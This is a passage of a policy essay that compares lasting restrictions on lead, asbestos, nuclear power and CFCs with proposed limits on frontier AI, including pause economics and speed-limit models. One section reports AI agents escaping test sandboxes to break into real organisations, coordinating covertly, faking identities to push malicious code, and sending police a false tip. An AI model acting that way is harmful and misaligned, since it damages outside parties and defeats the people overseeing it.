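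| Barriers to reversal | New cars, new refinery equipment, a favourable court ruling | EU law and the WTO ruling | Dismantling, the 2021 settlement, votes by nearly every party |

### Evidence of harm

A restriction can last without much evidence that the technology has hurt anyone, as Germany's reactor closures show. Restrictions have also failed despite strong evidence of harm. New York City's early ban on leaded gasoline lasted more than three years, and many other cities and states had bans too (Library of Congress, 2022). These bans followed the deaths of refinery workers, but leaded gasoline still took over the market.

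The American asbestos ban failed in 1991 because the law required much more than proof that asbestos was toxic. Rothschild argues that Congress did not fix the problems that defeated the ban when it amended the law in 2016, and that they have continued to frustrate the agency. The usefulness of health evidence therefore depends on what a regulator has to prove.

Evidence did matter at particular moments. The 1982 attempt to relax the lead limits might well have succeeded without the blood survey. Japan was the first country to ban leaded gasoline completely. Its industry ministry and car makers already had a motive to remove lead, but the Library of Congress also credits a lead poisoning scare at a busy Tokyo crossing, which some car engineers considered an emotional reason to change a fuel. As in the United States, it is hard to say what either reason would have achieved alone.

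### Wealth and national habits

The restrictions may have lasted because of the country rather than the product. A rich state with capable officials might restrict harmful products early and keep them restricted. Coad, Biggi and Giuliani (2021), in *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations*, tested the part about acting early. They collected by hand the years in which countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the insecticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and made drivers wear seatbelts. They then compared these dates to see whether richer countries acted earlier and whether countries that were early with one measure were early with the rest.

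A country's level of economic development was often a poor predictor of an early ban, and an early ban on one product did little to predict how quickly the country would act on another. Canada, for example, was among the first countries after Japan to ban leaded gasoline, but it banned asbestos only in 2018. It was equally rich in both cases, but it had asbestos mines to protect.

The data record when governments acted, not whether their laws lasted or people obeyed them. Brazil would count as having banned asbestos in 2017, although its mine still exports asbestos. So the study is good evidence against the idea that some countries are generally better at regulating early, but weaker evidence about why restrictions last.

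International agreements may matter more than wealth. *Implementation of national policies for a total asbestos ban*, a study of 108 countries, found that governments that had adopted both the International Labour Organization's asbestos convention and the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, were more likely to move towards a total ban. According to the study, the treaties made this easier. But governments that already intend to ban asbestos are more likely to sign a treaty about it, which probably explains part of the link.

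### Nuclear phase-outs that ended in repeal

Like Germany, Belgium and Sweden restricted nuclear power, but they later changed course. Belgium's law of January 2003 banned new reactors and limited the seven existing ones to 40 years of operation. These were due to close between 2015 and 2025, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Act on nuclear energy for industrial electricity production*.

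Belgium's parliament began to relax the phase-out timetable before the first reactor closed. World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear* reports that Doel 1 should have closed in February 2015, but amendments in 2013 and 2015 gave it another ten years. The first reactor to close was Doel 3, in September 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and a government that included the Greens had decided to keep the two newest reactors running for ten years beyond 2025.

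On 15 May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the nuclear phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Two of the governing parties had long wanted this, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium abandons nuclear exit plans*, and two opposition parties voted with them. Only the Greens voted against. The energy minister, Mathieu Bihet, promised a "realistic and resilient energy model" after two decades of hesitation, DW reported. The vote also allowed new reactors, and S&P Global reported that the two newest plants could now run until 2045.

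After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament aimed to close every nuclear reactor by 2010. Only the two at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, closed under this policy, in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites. The centre-right government wanted low-carbon electricity and a secure supply, and the Centre Party, which had opposed nuclear power for decades, had agreed to a compromise the year before.

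These reversals count against the idea that a gradual timetable makes a restriction last. Belgium's first closure was due twelve years after the law passed, and Sweden gave itself thirty years. The plants kept running in the meantime, so each new parliament had working plants it could choose to keep. Germany's 2002 law had the same weakness. The gradual American lead limits worked better because each year fewer drivers and refiners had a reason to want lead back.

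Compensation did not prevent reversal either. Swedish policy changed even though Barsebäck's owner had received a share in another nuclear plant as part of its compensation. German operators lobbied for more years of operation despite their allowances. The lead and asbestos restrictions lasted without any comparable payment to producers.

The World Nuclear News report also covers Denmark, where parliament approved a study of nuclear power after banning it for 40 years. Denmark had no commercial reactors, so no operator had lost anything or had a plant to reopen. The ban was easy to keep for most of those 40 years, and interest in changing it came from politicians worried about energy.

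### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, nontoxic chemicals used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and make plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricted CFCs. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the treaty with halting 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

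DuPont, which had once helped to launch leaded gasoline, was the largest producer of CFCs, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). It first fought restrictions as lead and asbestos companies had, by asking for two or three more years of research. A spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. The losses from restrictions would have been smaller than those totals, since most of those industries would have continued with another chemical.

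Customers began to abandon CFCs before the government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them in its sprays, and others followed. The United States then banned most aerosol uses. American producers now had more factories than they needed, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for over a decade. European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays, and American companies lost an estimated fifth of the world market.

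DuPont had found possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1980 the company patented a way to make HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute. But Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". When the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped paying for the research.

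In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and EPA officials began to talk of an immediate 85% cut in production. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the commercial reasoning. The substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the main CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them, so profits would be higher. No customer would pay that much while CFCs were freely available, but a restriction would create the market. Buyers were unlikely to resist strongly because the chemical was a small part of their products' cost. If it accounted for 1% of a refrigerator's cost, a tenfold increase in its price would raise the refrigerator's cost by 9%.

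DuPont preferred a treaty to stricter American rules because such rules would have helped its European competitors again. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 an expert panel found that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

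Scientific evidence played a part in DuPont's support for limits on CFCs, along with the threat of domestic regulation and the chance of better profits. *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, a policy statement, says the company's position evolved with the best available evidence, and a DuPont representative told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. The company's own scientists had calculated in 1986 that rising production would cause significant ozone loss. But DuPont supported limits that same year, before it had the proof it used to demand, since aircraft measurements firmly linked chlorine to the ozone hole only in 1987.

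*Du Pont*, a hostile history from Greenpeace, makes the stronger accusation that the company's strategy had always been to control the market for replacements. But DuPont stopped its research into replacements for several years in the early 1980s, which a company with that strategy would hardly have done. It seems more likely that DuPont saw the opportunity once it expected to lose the old business anyway.

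DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Electronics manufacturers began to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed their process so the boards needed no cleaning, which hurt the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and put limits on HCFCs, a group of substitutes that DuPont was counting on. But the company had already committed to leaving CFCs, and in 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

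Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) also concludes that the chemical industry's move from opposition to support helped the Protocol succeed. General Motors had made a similar change when it began to sell cars that needed unleaded fuel. The makers of tetraethyl lead and the owners of chrysotile mines kept fighting restrictions because they had no replacement product of comparable value to offer.

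### What the incumbents stood to gain

Of the conditions in the table, the position of incumbents best separates the restrictions that held from those that failed. Restrictions tended to hold when no firm with influence over the government making the decision would gain much from a repeal. Germany passed the long extension for its nuclear plants in 2010, when the operators wanted it, but kept to the nuclear exit in 2022, when they no longer did. Large American refiners helped defend the lead limits. Canada's asbestos mining companies had much to gain from overturning the French ban, but they had no influence over the French parliament and had to rely on a trade tribunal.

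This condition depends partly on substitutes. DuPont could come to support CFC limits because it had something else to sell, and refiners could defend the lead limits because they had other ways to raise octane. But a substitute on the market isn't enough if the firms whose support matters don't own it or haven't invested in it. Substitutes for CFCs existed throughout the early 1980s, when DuPont was still resisting further limits.

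Belgium fits this explanation poorly. Engie, which operated the Belgian reactors, had been preparing to close them and agreed to run two of them longer only after lengthy negotiations. The demand for an extension came mainly from politicians who feared an electricity shortage. German politicians faced the same gas crisis but allowed an extension of only three and a half months. The operators were reluctant in both countries, so their reluctance cannot explain the difference. The German parties' commitment to the exit probably explains it, since nearly all of them had voted for it in 2011, while Belgian parliaments had already postponed closures twice.

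Barriers to reversal explain more in Germany now that workers are dismantling the reactors. But this work started because the restriction had already survived, so it explains why the exit is likely to continue, not how the exit survived the gas crisis. The same is true of the refinery equipment that replaced lead. A restriction that lasts for a few years can change what firms own and therefore what they want, which makes it easier to maintain.

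### Norms, blame and doubtful profits

Some valuable technologies have met resistance that had little to do with a competing product. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from Jeffrey Heninger's studies of solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, but warns that it states some conclusions more confidently than its author believes them. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and activists have largely prevented even small experiments. For nuclear power, safety rules raised American construction costs roughly tenfold. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought covid vaccines forward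 by more than a month, but nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint to social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would risk its standing among doctors and perhaps its existence, a much heavier penalty than a fine. Norms can also change quickly in a small field. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Norms help explain why restrictions on nuclear power lasted in Germany, where opposition to it had been part of the Greens' identity for forty years. They explain the restrictions on lead less well, since most drivers thought leaded gasoline was normal when the EPA began to restrict it.

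AI Impacts describes an incentive for regulators to be cautious, which is that they get blamed for approving a product that harms people, but few people notice when they delay one that would have helped. This favors restrictions on a new vaccine trial or reactor, which cannot go ahead without their permission. Lead and asbestos were already on sale, so they stayed there if officials did nothing, and officials who tried to ban them risked a public defeat in court, like the EPA's in 1991. The same incentive therefore protects restrictions that require approval before sale, but may weaken those that have to remove a product afterwards.

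The biggest uncertainty in the essay is who would have profited. Society would gain from earlier vaccines or cleaner electricity, but much of the gain would be better health, which companies can't easily charge for. Pfizer might have earned little more by selling its vaccine two months sooner. Companies' potential profit in these cases could therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Lead, asbestos and German reactors involve smaller totals but are better tests, because Ethyl, the mine owners and the reactor operators knew what they stood to lose and fought to keep it.

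### What three chosen cases cannot prove

This comparison includes lead, asbestos and German nuclear power because their restrictions lasted. They are enough to refute the claim that no restriction on a profitable product survives for decades, but they do not show how often one does. Estimating that would require a list of restrictions compiled without regard to how they ended, and the forgotten failures would be as hard to find as the abandoned technologies that Maas describes.

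Choosing cases because they succeeded also makes common conditions look important. Suppose 90% of restricted products have a decent substitute and substitutes make no difference to whether a restriction lasts. There would still be a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that three successful cases all had substitutes. Adding failures such as the Belgian law reduces this problem, but those failures were also chosen because they were well known and easy to compare.

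If each of the table's six conditions could only be present or absent, they could combine in 64 ways, and three cases can cover at most three of those. No case shows what happens when a restriction has strong health evidence behind it but a united industry opposes it and the technology has no substitute. Maxwell and Briscoe say that political values, science and economic incentives were all necessary for the Montreal Protocol, but a single treaty that had all three cannot show that each was necessary.

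The cases also influenced one another. The judges who upheld the lead rule relied on a decision about asbestos-like waste, and the WTO's ruling for France protected later asbestos bans elsewhere. Counting every country that banned asbestos as a separate success would therefore exaggerate the evidence.

A restriction that has lasted so far may still fail. Belgium's nuclear phase-out law was 22 years old when parliament repealed it. Germany's 2011 nuclear exit law is 15 years old, and the American chrysotile rule is less than three years old.

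## Could evidence of harm or good substitutes sustain limits on AI?

The companies that build *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are rich and influential, and most want to keep building. A legal limit on their best products would therefore lack the condition that best separated restrictions that held from those that failed. Strong evidence of harm might make up for this by turning voters and judges against the companies. A good substitute might change what the companies want, as it did for DuPont.

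The most ambitious American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It has not left committee, but TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will bring it back in January 2027.

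### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, but about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, they coordinated by using an internal software registry as a message board, and ran their own code inside 41 of the programs that serve Hugging Face's datasets. Nobody had ordered the attack, which the agents carried out to try to do better on the test.

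Other companies then found similar cases. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and discovered three in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Google and Meta confirmed break-ins too, and by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers the main cases up to October, and Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes a later one at WorkOS, an American software company. The known damage is mostly small:

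| Date in 2026 | System | What it did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May and 9 June | Unidentified agents, possibly OpenAI's | Tried to hack Canada's national archives | No sign of a breach |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent | Entered an Australian health statistics portal | No access to personal information |
| July | About 700 OpenAI agents | Broke into Hugging Face | Ran code on its systems |
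| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model | Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | None; the tip went to spam |
| 25–30 October | ARTEX, a security tool | Copied customer data from WorkOS | Loss of names, contact details and business messages |

The WorkOS breach did the clearest harm to outsiders. A security researcher was testing ARTEX, a tool that searches for weaknesses in computer systems, when it left its test environment. It found an old internal application that WorkOS had left open to the internet and that accepted an easily guessed identifier. WorkOS noticed five days later, after the tool had finished downloading data. The researcher came forward, called the breach an accident and claimed to have deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that the tool was responsible, but nobody has explained publicly how it left the test environment.

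These cases are a small part of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed safeguards, tried to escape sandboxes or otherwise misbehaved. Some came from tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and most are not known to have hurt outsiders. In late October, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #192* that people testing security had carried out most of the important hacks, so there had been no major damage yet, but he did not expect that luck to last.

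### Harm, capability and forecasts

The case for limits combines observed harm, tests of what models can do, and forecasts of catastrophe. Sanders used all three in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026. He cited the Australian breach, the British prime minister's warning about a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he also listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, but gives no evidence that AI caused them.

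The most widespread observed harms come from people misusing AI. AI100, a panel convened by Stanford University, assesses AI every five years. Its November 2026 report cites FBI figures showing that Americans lost almost $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The panel attributes much of this roughly $4.3 billion rise to AI, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Fake intimate images made without consent increased by 1,600% between 2023 and 2025.

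The panel also cites a finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. But Anthropic found slower hiring without higher unemployment, and a Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours. None of these figures isolates AI's effect as well as a blood test isolates lead. The crime total, for instance, includes frauds that would have happened without AI.

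Capability tests are more precise, but their results depend on the conditions. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of one set of test runs. The model could not complete the task in those tests without escaping, so the figure is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. If the rate were similar across hundreds of thousands of runs, a company could still see thousands of attempts.

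A test can also cause a real incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. The model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people.

Forecasts of extinction are much harder to check because there is no record of similar events to calculate a rate from. Hinton's range is his judgement, and another expert with the same information could reasonably give a very different number.

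In the historical cases, deaths changed policy most effectively once someone had counted them nationwide. The deaths of lead workers in 1924 led only to short-lived city bans, while the French government announced its asbestos ban almost as soon as INSERM estimated the national death toll. Measurements that did not prove harm by themselves also mattered. The American blood survey, for example, helped save the lead limits.

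Forecasts of harm also led to restrictions, but it usually took a frightening event to strengthen them. The prediction that CFCs would destroy ozone was enough to start restrictions in the United States, which banned most aerosol uses. The Montreal Protocol strengthened the limits after the ozone hole was discovered. In Germany, fear of a possible accident produced the first nuclear exit law, but parliament had already relaxed it when the Fukushima accident led to tighter limits.

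### Would the incidents keep a limit in place?

Memorable failures can influence policy for decades, which is one reason to think evidence of harm could sustain limits on AI. AI Impacts observes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of human challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. It is hard to know whether such events change people's minds or just give existing opponents a good example, but either way they help people defend a restriction long after it begins.

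Public opinion also favours limits. The AI100 panel cites a Pew survey in which only 17% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of experts. Sanders quoted a poll in which 81% thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. But the panel also cites an experiment in which people who heard that AI was replacing jobs became less likely to take part in politics, so widespread dislike of AI may not produce much pressure for a law.

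Those who doubt that incidents will build a lasting case for limits argue that companies can fix the faults. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their break-ins to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, and outside researchers agree that simple fixes would have prevented parts of it. If the doubters are right, the incidents justify better sandboxes but not a ban.

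Asbestos producers made a similar argument for controlled use. The argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because a company can find out within days whether a sandbox works, while asbestos factories had to wait decades. But the WorkOS breach involved a lone researcher, and controlling every such user would be as hard as supervising every carpenter who sawed an asbestos sheet. Other AI executives and safety researchers told Mills they doubted companies could prevent all problematic behaviour, since a model may find a method no human had considered.

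The quality of the evidence could also become a problem. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents compiled by Manifold Security, an AI security company. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident. They fully explained the cause in 24% of cases and identified the exact model and version in only 12%. Outsiders studying these incidents depend largely on what the companies choose to release, whereas researchers studying lead could take their own blood samples.

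A limit on AI might also fail to produce evidence that it works. Officials could point to falling blood lead levels as a sign that the lead limits were working. If a pause on AI prevented a catastrophe, nobody would see what had been prevented, and the pause would look unnecessary. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias adds that people usually judge what was lost by blocking a technology by looking at places that went ahead with it. A worldwide pause would leave no such place, so its drawbacks and benefits would remain matters of opinion.

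The law might not require proof of past harm, since the *Ethyl* ruling let the EPA limit lead as a precaution. Sanders asked for similar caution when he told the Senate that he would "rather [be] safe than sorry". But if Congress required regulators to show that no less restrictive measure would work, as it once did for asbestos, disputed forecasts would be a poor basis for a ban.

The incidents so far are better evidence for rules on testing, security and disclosure than for a limit on new training runs. Such a limit would leave the models that caused those incidents in use. A disaster on the scale of Fukushima might create support for much stricter limits, but its effects would be hard to predict. AI Impacts notes that Chernobyl was a strong argument for building reactors more carefully, yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them.

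### Keeping the existing models

A limit on new training runs would let people keep the AI they already use. A government could set a *compute threshold*, a legal limit on how much computation companies may use to train a model, and leave existing models on the market. Those models would substitute for the stronger ones that companies could no longer train.

How well they would substitute depends on what customers gain from each new model. Some evidence suggests that the latest one is not always essential. In *AI #197*, published in early December, thezvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as the newest frontier model but was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, which was more than two months old. He found the new model more intelligent but less useful in many ways. But he had reported in October that Anthropic's growth picked up again after it released Opus 5.5, which suggests that customers do pay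 for improvements.

Some of that growth may have come from competitors. If a customer switches from one company's model to another's slightly better one, the second company gains all the revenue, but the customer gains only the improvement. A new model can therefore be worth more to the company that makes it than to the economy. A limit on every company would remove this motive to race, but it would also stop a company that was behind from catching up by training a better model.

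Existing models could also improve without a larger training run. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the panel's view that a shortage of data and computing power is shifting progress towards extra computation while a model works on an answer. This would make older models better substitutes, but it would also make a compute threshold less effective at preventing dangerous capabilities.

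Governments could also favour narrower systems, which do one kind of task. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Sanders accepts that AI is valuable in research and healthcare, and specialised systems might provide part of that value without a general-purpose model. An office that wants one product to write software, answer customers and summarise contracts would find them a weaker substitute. ARTEX also showed that a narrow purpose doesn't guarantee safety.

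### A model of a two-year pause

Bayesian Investor's blog post *financial costs of an ai pause* (May 2026), also posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates how a limit on new AI training would affect share prices. Its author wanted to protect a personal portfolio and judge how much political opposition a pause would face. The estimates are one person's, and they rest on some assumptions the author calls "fairly arbitrary".

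In the model, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The restrictions apply to data centres above a threshold roughly matching the best AI released in 2026. They cut spending on training by 90% and slow progress in AI capabilities to a fifth of its normal speed. Companies continue to sell existing models, and cheaper computing power increases their use. After the two years, progress runs at half the rate it would have had without regulation.

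The author calls the share of AI's near-term value that requires new frontier training runs *training dependence*, and tests values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. The table shows the immediate fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for each value and for different assumptions about AI's importance to economic growth:

| AI's role in growth | Training dependence 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
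| One technology among several | 18.9% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Intermediate | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| The main driver | 24.6% | 31.8% | 35.9% |

The central estimate is 27.8%. Frontier AI companies lose 69% of their value and chip makers 56%, while companies outside AI fall by 12% and recover almost completely within a year. The whole index is still down 17.6% after a year. It regains part of its initial loss because investors in the model overreact at first.

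The share of AI's near-term value that requires new training matters less than one might expect. Even if that share is only a quarter, the index falls by 22.2%. The length of the pause matters even less, since the index falls by 27.5% with a one-year pause and 29.6% with a four-year pause. Investors in the model seem to react mostly to slower growth over the following decade, including any caused by the regulation that the author expects after the pause.

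That growth is very speculative. Without a pause, revenue in the model's fast-growing AI segment rises from $930 billion in 2027 to about $200 trillion in 2040, more than the world economy produces today. The output also includes an "implied" loss of $840 trillion for AI companies, nearly twelve times the total value of all the shares in the model. The author does not use that figure for the share-price estimates, but it is a reason not to rely on their precision.

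Real share prices are only weak evidence of how investors would react to a compulsory two-year pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the company announced new safety measures, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Investors evidently did not think a short voluntary delay would ruin the company, but they might react differently to a long compulsory one.

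### Is a capped model like unleaded fuel?

The model's revenue figures are more useful than its share prices for comparing a capped AI model with unleaded fuel. With a pause, AI revenue in 2028 is $911 billion, only 2% less than the year before, compared with $1.52 trillion without a pause. Existing models and the limited progress still allowed therefore provide about 60% of the revenue expected without a pause. That share falls to 50% in 2029 and 13% in 2040. If revenue is a fair guide to value, a capped AI model fails the 90% test from the first year and falls further short over time.

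Unleaded fuel did the same job as leaded fuel, and it became a better substitute as drivers replaced their old cars and refiners bought new equipment. A capped AI model can do what people use AI for now, but it may not be able to do the new tasks for which they would buy a stronger model. The comparison with leaded fuel therefore works well for a short limit on AI but poorly for a permanent one, unless frontier progress slows by itself.

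The amounts at stake are also much larger. The AI revenue lost in 2028 is about $604 billion, roughly 50 times the highest estimate of the annual cost to Germany of closing its reactors, which includes early deaths from air pollution. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the AI figure is worldwide and counts revenue instead of net value, and customers would spend some of the money on other things. But even a tenth of the AI figure would far exceed the net value at stake in any of the three historical cases.

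A capped model would make a limit easier to keep because customers would lose nothing they already had, and people rarely campaign for a product they have never used. AI companies would also own the substitute, unlike the makers of tetraethyl lead, and could save most of their spending on training. Over time, though, competitors would probably catch up with the best permitted models and push prices down. The leading AI companies would then be selling an ageing product in a more crowded market, whereas DuPont could expect higher profits from replacing CFCs. Bayesian Investor expects "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause.

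### What military demand changes

For a military buyer, the quality of a substitute for unrestricted AI depends on what other countries are allowed to build and whether they obey. An army with a capped model may be much worse off if its opponent has a stronger one, whereas a driver with unleaded fuel is no worse off because a driver abroad still uses leaded. The AI100 panel found that military AI had become a "transformative force in active conflicts" and that governments increasingly treat rules for AI as a question of national security.

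Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although he supports slowing down. The argument does not depend on his motives, because a country that stops while its rival continues gives up military strength as well as sales. France did not have to give up military strength to ban asbestos, nor did Germany to phase out nuclear power.

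A limit that both sides observed would remove much of this problem, because neither would fall behind. The Sanders–Casar bill calls for international agreements, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The small number of American and Chinese developers at the frontier would make an agreement easier to negotiate. Checking compliance would be harder because, according to AI Impacts, a data centre training a model may look much like one updating a search engine.

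A government could instead exempt its armed forces, much as American law still permits leaded fuel in small aircraft. That exemption did little to undermine the removal of lead, because these aircraft use a tiny share of the country's gasoline and the harm depends on how much lead they emit. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different, because a single powerful system could pose a global risk. In that case, one exempt training run could cause the disaster the limit was supposed to prevent.

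## Could gradual limits or compensation sustain limits on AI?

Frontier AI companies would probably fight a ban, but some are now asking for slower progress. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate essays proposing limits on how fast or how far AI should advance. A speed limit would cost the companies less than a ban, because they could still build stronger models later. Two economic models suggest it could also serve the public better than no limit.

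### Going slowly when mistakes are permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one, and nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If it comes, the damage grows with the power of the technology, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. For example, suppose people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it has a 10% chance of striking in any year. Ten years without a disaster lower the 50% to about 26%.

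A sector should adopt the new technology when:

yearly gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

For example, suppose a sector produces $100 million a year with the old technology and would produce $120 million with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology would also cause $180 million of damage a year, for a net loss of $60 million, and the sector would have an even chance of being stuck with it. If people discount future income at 5% a year and the old technology never improves, the lost output from the old technology is worth $2 billion. If the new technology's output and damage both grow by 2% a year, the net losses are worth another $2 billion. The sector should therefore wait to adopt the new technology until the yearly chance of disaster falls below 1%.

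If the new technology grows by 4% a year instead, the net losses rise to $6 billion, and the sector should wait until the chance falls below 0.5%. The model's most surprising result is that society should often adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. The possible damage grows faster too, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Early on, faster growth can instead favor faster adoption, because it also makes the new technology more useful sooner.

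The case for waiting depends on some sectors being unable to switch back after adopting the new technology by mistake. If every sector could switch back, each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better. Faster growth can also justify faster adoption if the technology would still be worth using in some sectors after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed, mostly for simplicity, that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If people could learn about the danger only by using the technology, waiting would teach them nothing.

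*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A company learns by doing when it scales a technology up, and by waiting when a side effect takes time to appear. It cannot undo the scaling, and waiting delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to gamble, because other people bear part of the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or how willing it is to gamble, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

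Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that rises as the regulator learns more. A regulator might let a company double its scale each year while test results are not alarming, and keep the cap where it is if they are. The company may grow more slowly than the cap allows, and when a company that likes risk chooses to do so, its caution also benefits the public.

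They also prove that, among rules with this worst-case guarantee, only the speed limit gives the regulator no reason to abandon it partway. This result seems directly relevant to why restrictions last, but the regulator in the model never changes goals. Germany extended its reactors' lives in 2010 because an election had brought in a government with different goals, which no mathematical property of the 2002 law could have prevented. The model also has one company, no foreign rivals, and a regulator who can see how far the company has scaled. A cap would do little good if companies were already more cautious than the public, or if waiting didn't help anyone learn more or make the technology safer.

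### The essays of 30 November

Amodei worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks current models cannot do this but may be able to soon. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies with access like that of employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safeguards that keep pace with capabilities. Under the last requirement, the authorities could block training or use of a model that passed certain limits without better safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

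The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Amodei says that even this shorter wait prevents a new model from improving its successor immediately (quoted in Reece 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Anthropic also moved pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems.

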